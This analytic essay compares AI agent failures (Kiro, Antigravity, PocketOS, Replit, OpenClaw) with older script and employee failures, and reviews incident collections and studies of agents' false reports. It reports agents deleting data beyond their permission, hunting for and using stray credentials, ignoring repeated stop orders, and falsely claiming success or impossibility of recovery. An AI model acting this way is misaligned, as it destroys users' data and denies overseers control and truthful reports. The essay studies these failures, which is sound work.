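In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services. The company and employees speaking anonymously have given different accounts of what happened.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* describes the first case. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning remove the running system and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

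The second is a statement on Amazon's website, in which Amazon attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon says the disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China.

The two versions contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration, so it does not directly dispute the 13 hours. It also does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times had already printed Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two mainly disagree over whether to call Kiro's action or the engineer's permissions the cause.

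They also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of another disruption in the preceding months. In a statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. So there seems to have been a second event of some sort, and Amazon objects to the newspaper's account of where it happened.

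Amazon's explanation is plausible. Deleting a system and rebuilding it is a normal technique, and GitHub's test suite did it before every run. Someone with the same permissions could have done this to Cost Explorer by hand. But wide permissions do not explain why nobody stopped the change. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Either the engineer agreed to the deletion or somebody had let Kiro proceed without asking. A senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the latter. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which addresses a process failure as well as a badly configured role.

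Gizmodo pointed out in reply to Amazon that a person could have made this error but didn't. We can't tell from one outage, though, whether an engineer would have made the same choice, or how often. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the article gives no figures.

There are reasons to doubt both accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, while the employees are anonymous and some were already sceptical of AI coding tools. Later reporting suggests that opinion inside Amazon was less settled than its public statements implied. Fortune (2026) reported that staff listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later series of outages, in an internal document prepared for a meeting about them, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those outages involved AI and that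 AI did not cause it.

The phrase "user error" can also obscure what happened, because giving an agent too much access is itself a human error. This ambiguity is a reason to leave out the case of a Swedish television series whose finished edit disappeared from a production server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor". Without more detail, we can't tell whether an agent deleted the files.

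### A wiped drive

The deletion of a photographer's files in November 2025 is the closest of these cases to an ordinary script bug. The photographer, identified as Tassos M, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program that sorts photographs by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command targeted the whole D: drive instead of the cache.

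Tassos M had switched on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking the user. He accepted part of the blame but also blamed Google for building a tool with no protection against an obviously dangerous command. Recovery software could not save most of the deleted files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). Google said it was investigating.

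Steam's Linux script had wiped users' files in much the same way ten years earlier. The difference is that any programmer at Valve could have caught Steam's faulty line before release, whereas only Tassos M could have caught Antigravity's faulty command, at an approval step that Turbo mode removes. He knew only a little programming, so he might well have approved the command anyway.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

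After three of these deletions, the user asked the agent about what it had done and got a reply that read like a confession. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Antigravity's wrote that it was "horrified". Crane put the confession in his headline and presented it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

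A language model produces a confession the same way it produces any other reply. It receives the conversation so far, including the commands, their results and the user's new question, and generates text that is likely to follow. It has no separate record of its reasons to look up. Its explanation of why it wrote the command may be correct, but nothing in this process guarantees that.

Some of the PocketOS confession is easy to check against the session log, which would show whether Crane had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before acting. But the log cannot confirm the claim that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. That is a sensible explanation of what went wrong, but an engineer who had read only the log could also have suggested it, so the confession adds little to the log.

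The user's question also shapes the agent's answer. Tassos M asked Antigravity whether he had ever given it permission to delete all the files on his drive. That question presupposes the deletion and implies that the agent was at fault, and language models tend to give answers that fit a question's premises. News reports then passed on the agent's explanations. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) attributes the deletion to an error in reading the folder's location, based on the agent's own review of its logs. That explanation may well be right, but it has the same weakness as the apology. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and advised readers to treat some details with caution because they came from the chatbot.

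People usually find a confession convincing because the speaker risks something by making it. An engineer who admits to deleting a database risks a reprimand or worse, so has little reason to invent the story. An agent faces no such risk, and an apology is a likely reply to an angry customer. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was false. That its account of panicking was embarrassing is not a good enough reason to quote it as fact while dismissing its account of the backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

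The full log, including any reasoning the model wrote before it acted, would be better evidence. That reasoning can also be incomplete, but at least it is not a reply to an accusation. An investigator could also rerun the task many times from the same starting point with one change, such as removing the stray token. In the PocketOS case, the claim that the agent was trying to fix the credential mismatch comes from Crane and the confession, so it is less certain than the token and the delete request, which Railway confirmed.

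### How well the older incidents match

The table shows each case's answers on the three tests, alongside the most similar incident involving older automation. A case is fully different in kind only if the answers are no, yes and yes.

| AI agent incident | Nearest older incident | Would a script or an employee with the same access have produced the same outcome? | Was there a step that neither would take? | Would the usual safeguards have failed? |
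|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Atlassian, 2022: an API deleted whatever it was pointed at, without warning | A script, no. An employee, possibly | No. People also look for another password | No. A narrower token or a delayed deletion would have worked |
| Replit, July 2025 | DigitalOcean, 2017: an automated test had access to the live database | Yes, a script that clears test data could have | Possibly, if the agent acted against eleven clear warnings | No. Separate databases would have prevented it |
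| Kiro, December 2025 | GitHub: a test suite destroyed and recreated the live database | Yes | None known | Probably not. The usual second approval was missing |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Steam, 2015: a clean-up line deleted everything the user owned | Yes | None known | No. Access to the project folder alone would have contained it |

None of the four meets the full standard. Replit comes closest on the second test, but the log could strengthen or weaken that assessment if Lemkin published it.

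The match with older failures is strongest in the systems around the agent. Crane's token and DigitalOcean's test credentials both gave access to production that the work did not require. Railway's API and Atlassian's both deleted live data without requiring confirmation. PocketOS, like GitLab, discovered during an emergency that it could not use the backups it was counting on. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" is an older safeguard that works by making people pause, but an agent can type the word itself. Crane therefore wants confirmation to reach a person by another route, such as a text message.

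Unlike a script, PocketOS's agent searched for a credential, which makes the phrase "the same access" harder to apply. A script usually has only the access its author gave it. Crane's token could have sat in its file for years beside a hundred scripts, and none would have used it unless somebody had programmed it to or an attacker had got in. Once an agent that looks for ways around obstacles can read the same files, its access includes every working credential in them, so an owner who checks only the permissions granted for the task will underestimate what the agent can do. Employees have always had similar access, and one in a hurry might also open a shared folder, find a colleague's password and use it.

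## Is an AI agent's failure more like a junior employee's?

AI agents resemble inexperienced staff in more ways than finding and using someone else's password. Suppose a manager tells a new employee to tidy up the test server. The instruction does not say which folders matter, so the employee guesses from their names. The employee's login has not arrived yet, so a senior colleague lends theirs. Nobody has mentioned that one of the folders feeds the live website. If the employee deletes that folder and the site goes down, most people would blame how the company runs things, and nobody would call it a new kind of failure.

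Agents get into trouble for similar reasons. Their instructions are often just as vague, Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions, and the PocketOS agent seems to have treated deleting a volume as a routine repair. If agents fail as junior staff do, employers already know most of the remedies. Ian Pay of the accountancy body ICAEW recommends several in its *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), including access controls, line management, performance reviews and segregation of duties (dividing a sensitive task so that nobody controls all of it). But he adds that companies should not simply copy how they manage people, because AI interprets information differently.

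### Delegating to someone you cannot watch

Economists and lawyers use principal-agent theory to explain what can go wrong when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. The agent can be a lawyer, an employee or a piece of software. The principal saves effort but has to leave some decisions to the agent, and often cannot see how the agent makes them. The agent may be careless or have different goals from the principal.

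*Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the theory to AI and examines four old problems: information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents. The first two arose at PocketOS. Crane did not know what his agent was about to do (information), and his token allowed far more than he intended (authority). The paper also quotes a standard summary of American agency law: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A script is close to such an automaton, so on this point AI agents are more like employees.

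In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 types of failure that occur when people delegate to AI agents, then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The types users rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, which is roughly the problem one would expect from principal-agent theory. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they judged short written scenarios.

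One objection is that software is easier to watch than an employee, because a computer can record every command. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that monitoring takes resources, and that even full access to an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent. The first point is more relevant to these incidents. A complete log is very useful to someone investigating afterward, but it does little for a user who isn't reading it while the agent is working.

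The theory fits less well where it assumes that the agent has its own interests, such as an employee's wish to do less work. The same paper defends this assumption by arguing that developers train AI agents to optimise objectives. The assumption may be useful for modelling agents, but it isn't needed to explain any of the deletions so far. A bad guess by an agent with too much access is enough to explain most of what happened.

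### A developer's first day

In June 2017 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have destroyed a company's production database on the first day of a first software job. The Register's *First-day-on-the-job dev* (2017) reproduces the post. The company had given the developer a guide to setting up a computer for programming. One step was to run a small script that created a personal test database and displayed its address, username and password. The developer was supposed to copy those details into the settings but instead used the ones printed in the guide, which belonged to the production database. The tests cleared existing data between runs, so running them emptied the production database.

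About half an hour passed before anyone worked out what had happened. The chief technology officer then told the developer to leave and never come back, and said lawyers would have to get involved.

Most people who read the story blamed the company. According to Quartz's *The tech world is rallying around a young developer*, Reddit users counted one mistake by the developer and several by the employer, which had no backup and had put a production password in a beginner's guide. In a poll by The Register, fewer than 1 per cent of 5,400 respondents thought the developer should lose their job, while 45 per cent thought the technology chief should. Yorick Peterse, the engineer who had deleted GitLab's database a few months earlier and had not been fired, told Quartz that a company should guide newcomers through a setup that involves production access.

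Nobody has verified the account. The Register asked readers to help identify the company, and Quartz cautioned, "If the story is real". The account is therefore poor evidence that these events took place. The mechanism is realistic, though, since test software destroyed live databases at GitHub and DigitalOcean. The reaction is better documented. Thousands of people in the industry thought that a company that leaves a production password exposed is responsible for what a newcomer does with it.

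An AI agent given the same guide could easily have made the same mistake, and it would be odd to judge the company less harshly because the newcomer was software. But that judgment is about blame, and a company can deserve all the blame for a loss even if the agent did something no newcomer would have done.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, lost control of an agent that was working on her email. (Alignment is research into making AI systems do what people intend.) She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can connect to email and other services, on a Mac mini. According to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected, she told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

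The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. Screenshots show Yue writing from her phone at 6:00 pm to ask what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its later message. Users can usually recover trashed and archived emails, so the lasting harm may have been small.

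Yue said this happened because the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the emails as well as the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that when the window fills up, the software replaces earlier material with a shorter version. This step, known as compaction, can lose details. In this case, the agent apparently kept the task but lost the condition attached to it.

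That diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in OpenClaw's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out. The agent's own account is as weak as the earlier confessions. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" only after Yue had restated the instruction in her question.

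The stop messages may have failed simply because of how they were worded. Other users told Yue that OpenClaw is programmed to abort when it receives the single word "stop", and PC Gamer noticed that she never sent the word alone. The PC Gamer reporter also raised the possibility that the whole episode was invented. If the screenshots are real, a frightened user could easily fail to trigger OpenClaw's emergency stop by adding other words, whereas a human assistant would have understood any of Yue's messages.

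When asked whether she had been testing the agent's safeguards or had made a rookie mistake, Yue answered "Rookie mistake tbh". She wrote that she had grown overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her test had the same weakness as Microsoft's internal run before the Azure DevOps outage.

It was fair for her to blame herself, since she had given the agent power to delete when she wanted only suggestions. A credential that let it read email but not move or delete it would have prevented the deletions, so the answer on the third test is no. The second test gives a less comfortable answer, because a script that lists old emails would not start deleting them, and a competent assistant would not carry on through three increasingly desperate orders to stop. Taken at face value, this case is stranger than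 any of the four database and drive deletions.

### Where the analogy fails

People tend to slow down before doing something they cannot undo, but only if they notice the danger. One Reddit user, as paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, complained about GitHub's coding assistant: "A human co-developer would pause and ask. Copilot does not." *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) makes the related point that a person may recognise when a task involves information too sensitive to delegate, while an AI agent may need explicit instructions. The developer in the 2017 story did not notice the danger, because running the tests looked harmless.

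Agents also sometimes ask unnecessarily. The Reddit posts contained 276 complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking and 81 about agents that asked when they should have continued. So agents can stop to ask, but these figures don't show how often they do so when they should, because complaints leave out the cases where an agent asked at the right moment.

Memory is a clearer difference. An employee might forget an instruction to wait for approval, but would rarely forget it while remembering the rest of the job in detail, as an agent can after compaction. This gap may be narrowing. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers released a new version with better memory and new safety features on 31 August 2026. Mittal and colleagues also found that complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31 per cent of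 the failures reported in January 2025 to 21 per cent in June 2026. Better models may explain the fall, but since the figure is a share of all complaints, it may also have fallen because other kinds of complaints grew faster.

A developer who has wiped a production database will probably be nervous about handling passwords for years, but a language model does not change as a result of one conversation. To correct it, its maker has to retrain it or somebody has to supply the lesson as text every time. OpenClaw's agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, which survives compaction, then told her "It won't happen again". That promise depended on the file, which covered only one installation and would work only if the model followed the written rule. The PocketOS agent had failed to follow written rules.

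On the other hand, a supplier can fix a fault for all its customers at once, while no employer can correct every junior developer at once. Replit made such a fix when it separated its databases after Lemkin's loss, and it also gave the agent access to its internal documentation.

Sanctions are harder to carry over from employees to AI agents. Principal-agent theory suggests giving the agent a stake in the result, through pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal. PocketOS could stop using an AI agent, but the agent has no evident reason to avoid that during the task. The agent's maker can exert control by rewarding and discouraging behaviour in training, but a small company that rents the agent cannot. Legal responsibility therefore falls on people and companies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* suggests that someone who picks an unsuitable agent may be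 liable for negligent selection, and that negligent supervision is the more likely claim when the agent picks other agents for parts of the job. Employers face similar claims over their staff.

An agent acts faster than an employee who types each command, but an employee who runs a script can be just as fast. The developer in the 2017 story emptied a database by running some tests. Supervisors also sometimes fail to stop an agent for reasons other than its speed. At PocketOS, nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, but Yue watched for at least three minutes and still could not stop the agent from her phone.

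The last difference is that copies of one model share the same blind spots, while a hundred junior employees would have different ones. Randomness in the copies' output means they will not all err on the same day. The shared blind spots matter most when one copy checks another, as when someone suggested to Yue that a second OpenClaw should monitor the first. If each checker missed one dangerous command in twenty, two independent checkers would both miss one in 400, but two copies that overlooked exactly the same commands would still miss one in twenty. Real copies would fall somewhere between these figures, and so would two employees trained by the same manager.

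### Reports of work that never happened

Lemkin complained that the Replit agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" shortly before it deleted his database. He also accused it of lying about a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces a news report with these complaints and adds that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people.

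The fictional records could be innocent, since developers routinely invent customers to test software. They are deceptive only if the agent passed them off as real or used them to hide a fault. SaaStr wrote that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but Fortune reported that the agent admitted what it had done when Lemkin questioned it.

The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible also has more than one explanation. Replit's chief executive said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Yet The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's public quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. A junior employee who had never heard of the backup system might also have told a customer that the data was gone. But the agent also claimed to have destroyed every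 version of the database, and missing documentation does not so easily explain a false claim about its own actions.

Researchers can study such reports without settling what the agent intended. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it has finished and the actual state of the system. In one set of simulated everyday apps, agents that explicitly signalled when they were done falsely reported success on 76 per cent of the tasks they failed. Rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 89 per cent. Easier tasks had more false successes, because agents looked around briefly and declared the job complete.

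The definition covers only false claims about completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe what the agent saw or did even when the task succeeded. A user might then have working code but wrongly believe it had been tested.

*AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work and counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that code worked when the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that a program produced the required results, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

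If nine employees' errors all made their work look finished, a manager would suspect a motive, but training could produce the same pattern in agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that the judges scoring the agents' work tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. If the judges used in training have the same weakness, they will reward confident endings whether or not the work is done. A model could then learn to write such endings without any plan to deceive a particular user. This explanation is an inference, and the pattern comes from only nine reports.

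People who conceal something normally know the truth and want somebody else to believe otherwise, often out of fear. Quartz connects the 2017 story with research on psychological safety, employees' confidence that they can take risks and make mistakes without being humiliated. Firing a newcomer who admits a mistake teaches everyone else to keep quiet. Companies can therefore get more honest reports from staff by punishing mistakes less, but there is no reason to expect that to work on an AI agent.

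A log can show that an agent's report was false, and even that the agent had the correct information, for example if a failed test result appeared just before it wrote that the test had passed. That is worse than ignorance, but it does not establish intent, because the log does not show why the agent wrote the false sentence. Researchers could test for a purpose by repeating the task and changing who will read the report or what follows from a failure. If false claims became more common when admitting a failure had worse consequences, that would be evidence of something closer to strategic concealment.

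Experiments reviewed in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) partly answer this question. Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible, and the agents would leave out the obstacle and report success. Anthropic now scores its models for "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. In Mittal and colleagues' Reddit sample, about a tenth of the reported failures involved actions the agent never took. Misreporting is therefore not limited to one angry customer's account of Replit.

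False reports can also spread from one agent to another. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents to which it gives parts of a job, without checking them. In the same way, a busy manager may repeat a junior employee's confident claim that the backups are fine when neither of them has checked. Trying to restore a backup would test the claim.

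## What do the collections of AI agent incidents show?

At least one other agent has searched for credentials as the PocketOS agent did. In a bug report on GitHub, a developer described asking an agent to find out why part of a program was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and used them in a request, which exposed them in external logs. The report is one of 547 collected in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. Three other studies from 2026 also collected hundreds or thousands of cases.

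These collections can show that a failure happens more than once, but they are much weaker evidence that it is new, because none of the four includes a comparison group of scripts or employees.

### Where the cases came from

| Collection | Source | Material examined | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two public databases of AI incidents | 3,754 records | 695 incidents |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records | 602 candidates | 487 records |
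| *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* | Bug reports on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools | 16,586 reports | 547 reports |
| Mittal and colleagues | Eight Reddit communities | 163,487 posts | 4,367 posts, with 6,623 failures |

Wang and colleagues searched the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, two collections that summarise publicly reported cases and link to the news coverage. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After reading the linked reports, they dropped 255 of 950 candidates because the system was not an agent, it had caused no harm, or the harm did not arise between the agent and a person. They then checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as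 they kept. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed incidents probably affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

Their definition of an agent is broad. The incidents go back to 2016 and include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 am and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person was involved in each thing the system did, and most of these systems were chatbots or similar tools. The other 242 are high-autonomy cases, including a telecoms company's incident-management bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake. The database entry for that bot dates from 2018, before anyone was using language models as agents, so this collection of AI incidents includes some older automation.

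The Agent Incident Registry has a stricter rule for evidence. Kumar and colleagues required a source they could retrieve and a quotation establishing the event, and they set aside 52 leads that had neither. They merged 115 duplicates, so ten articles about one deletion count as one incident. One person assigned the labels or made the final decision on them. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so this check could catch slips but couldn't show whether two people labeling the records independently would have agreed.

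*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* used a vote among three language models to select bug reports that described a safety failure. People then read the remaining 789 and removed set-up errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm. Two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author on test samples of 30 and 39 reports.

Mittal and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts because there were far too many to read. They tested it on 95 posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. About 95 per cent of the failure types it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures present. It may have missed a larger share in the full set, because most of the 95 were posts it had already flagged. The researchers counted only problems with how an agent carried out its work and excluded complaints that it was not good enough at a task.

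### The most common complaints

In the GitHub collection, 40.4 per cent of reports involve an agent violating an explicit constraint or instruction. Destructive operations appear in 24.5 per cent, authorisation bypasses (getting round an access control) in 18.3 per cent and deception in 15.7 per cent. The labels overlap, so these figures are not a breakdown of the whole collection, even though they add up to 98.9 per cent. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any that already existed. The agent instead changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* uses this report to illustrate both constraint violations and deception.

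The same study names these four as the top threats, although it counts slightly more reports of "contextual forgetting" (89) than of deception (86). In contextual forgetting, an agent loses track of the state of the work or of rules agreed earlier. "Deception" here means an unsupported claim about having done or investigated something, and the study says the word does not imply intent.

It rates 326 of the 547 reports as high or critical in severity. The top rating is for immediate, irreversible harm. Examples include the loss of 3,000 lines of working code and an unnecessary $2,400 bill for cloud services. Those are serious losses for one developer, but the same rating would also have to cover Knight Capital's $460 million loss. The ratings are therefore much more useful for comparing the reports with each other than with older disasters.

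Reddit users complain more about waste. In the largest group of failures in Mittal and colleagues' collection, 29.0 per cent of the total, agents run on without making progress, use far more resources than the job needs, or stop before finishing it. One user reported that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Failures to follow instructions, agreed plans or expected procedures make up 26.8 per cent; false accounts of the work, the tools or the system, 17.3 per cent; and errors about how much the agent may do on its own, 15.7 per cent.

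Only 1.3 per cent of the Reddit failures involved bypassing or disabling a security control, whereas 18.3 per cent of the GitHub reports involved authorisation bypasses. The definitions differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from where people choose to report different problems. Users have good reason to file a bug report when an agent breaks out of its permitted folder, but may only want to complain when it wastes their afternoon.

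The survey of experienced users suggests that complaints are a poor guide to which failures people encounter. Participants were shown types of failure and said which ones had happened to them. The share who had experienced a type had almost no relation to how often it appeared on Reddit. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure.

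Participants rated security circumvention and exposure of information as the most severe failures, both above 4 on a five-point scale. The most serious failures also tended to seem the hardest to notice. This may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Only 5 of 17 participants had experienced security circumvention, and 1 of 14 had experienced exposure of information. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Still, the pattern is plausible, because an agent that switches off a security check may leave no visible sign, whereas flattery appears in the reply itself. If the pattern holds, collections based on what users noticed will miss many of the worst failures.

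### New compared with what?

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes 14 of its categories as "entirely novel failure modes", meaning that the research papers it reviewed had not covered them. The study compared its GitHub reports with 185 papers on how AI-generated code goes wrong, selected from 22 leading publication venues from 2020 to 2025. The "novel" label therefore doesn't directly support the view that agents fail in a new way.

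Destructive operations, for instance, appear in 134 GitHub reports and none of the papers. Steam's script deleted people's files in 2015, but a search for papers on AI code generation would not find news reports about Steam or postmortems from GitLab and Atlassian. Insecure practices, also absent from the papers, include writing database queries that an outsider can hijack by typing commands into a form, a mistake human programmers have made for decades.

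The comparison shows what researchers had been overlooking. Ten of the papers dealt with copyright violations, compared with one GitHub report. That mismatch is a good reason to change what researchers study, but it doesn't show whether agents fail differently from scripts.

Mittal and colleagues provide better evidence on this question, although they were not trying to answer it. They looked for the research field that already studies each of their 23 failure types. For nine of them, the closest established term came from outside research on AI agents. The closest match for an agent departing from an agreed plan is conformance checking, a method for comparing how an organisation's work was done with how it was supposed to be done. Aviation researchers use "plan continuation error" for sticking to a plan after circumstances have changed, and "mode error" comes from the same cockpit research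 as automation surprises. "Scope creep" is an old term from project management.

A shared name weakens the claim that a failure was unheard of, but it does not prove a shared cause. A pilot may press on into bad weather because of tiredness or pressure to arrive on time, and neither explains why an agent sticks to an outdated plan. The researchers found no established term for three types of failure, including the most common complaint in their collection, an agent that keeps running without making progress. But ordinary programs have always been able to get stuck in a loop, so the lack of a research term is not good evidence that the failure is new.

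Wang and colleagues found all twelve of their failure types at both low and high autonomy, which seems to suggest the opposite of the GitHub study. They warn against reading much into this, calling it "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". They built the list from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and the categories are broad. For example, "boundary violation" covers both an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and an OpenAI agent that spent a journalist's money on a dozen eggs when asked only to find cheap ones.

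Almost any incident will fit an existing category when the categories are that wide, including many incidents that involved no AI. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails, for example, would fit under "failure goes undetected". The GitHub study used 33 narrower categories, which makes it easier to find some that nobody has written about. The number of "new" failure types therefore depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide them.

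How new these incidents look also depends on what they are compared with. The clearest contrast in Wang and colleagues' counts is in failures that were visible but that nobody had a real chance to stop. Of these 60 cases, 54 are at high autonomy. They don't treat this as a measure of how common such failures are, but it fits their argument that a more autonomous system does more before anyone can step in. That danger looks new compared with a chatbot, whose user reads each answer, but much less new compared with a script. The command that took down S3 and the job that deleted Microsoft's server in Brazil also acted before anyone could intervene.

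Researchers could compare agent incidents properly with older failures by applying one list of failure types to both agent incidents and a sample of ordinary outages, such as the 597 that Gunawi and colleagues studied. The taxonomy of AI privacy risks from which Wang and colleagues adapted their method made a similar comparison, between 321 incidents and a baseline from before AI. Ideally the people assigning the labels would not know whether an agent, a script or an employee had acted, although the details would often reveal this. Employees' mistakes would be the hardest to include, because companies rarely publish records of them.

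### Does harm increase with autonomy?

Kumar and colleagues label each record in the registry by how independently the system acted. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, the share with realized harm is 8 per cent for assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. These figures are very easy to misuse as proof that autonomy makes AI nearly seven times as dangerous.

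Kumar and colleagues reject that reading because of how the cases became public. Of the registry's 487 records, 202 describe either attacks or attempted attacks in the wild or failures with no adversary, and 179 of those involved realized harm. The other 285 are research demonstrations and responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a weakness in a product so that the maker can fix it. Only 5 of those involved realized harm, as expected, since such work usually aims to find problems before they hurt anyone.

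The mix of these cases varies by autonomy label. The percentages below are calculated from the registry's counts for the 336 records.

| Autonomy label | Records | Share that are attacks or no-adversary failures | Share with realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

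The two percentages rise almost together. Most of the assistant records come from researchers looking for weaknesses in products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. More than half of the fully autonomous systems are in the registry because of an attack or an accident. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of cases, the shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no steady rise. These adjusted figures are uncertain, because the group of systems that ask for approval contains only one or two records of some kinds.

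The autonomy label describes the most independent action the system took during the event, regardless of its settings or advertising. The same agent will tend to get a higher label when it deletes a folder without asking than when it asks first. The label therefore depends partly on the failure it is supposed to help explain.

This evidence doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. There are good reasons to expect a system that waits for approval to do less damage, as long as somebody reads the requests. But the registry has no pairs of similar systems doing similar work at different levels of autonomy, which we would need to test this.

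### Failures without an attacker

The registry's closest matches to PocketOS and Replit are its 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which involved realized harm. Fewer than half of the 92 involve an AI agent. By the registry's counts by autonomy, a generative AI system took the action in only 38, with realized harm in 34. Another 44 are almost certainly failures of self-steering physical machines, such as driverless vehicles and robots, since the registry contains 44 records of that type. In the remaining ten, the system did not take the action itself, and a person probably acted on its output.

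Thirty-eight cases are still enough to establish that agents cause real harm when nobody is attacking them. The GitHub collection adds many more such cases, because *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* defines safety as the absence of unintended harm in ordinary, well-meant use. Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software account for over 65 per cent of its reports. These are routine jobs that require an agent to change things, but they may also be the jobs people give agents most often.

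Safety tests often focus on attackers. To illustrate this, Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for prompt injection. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use.

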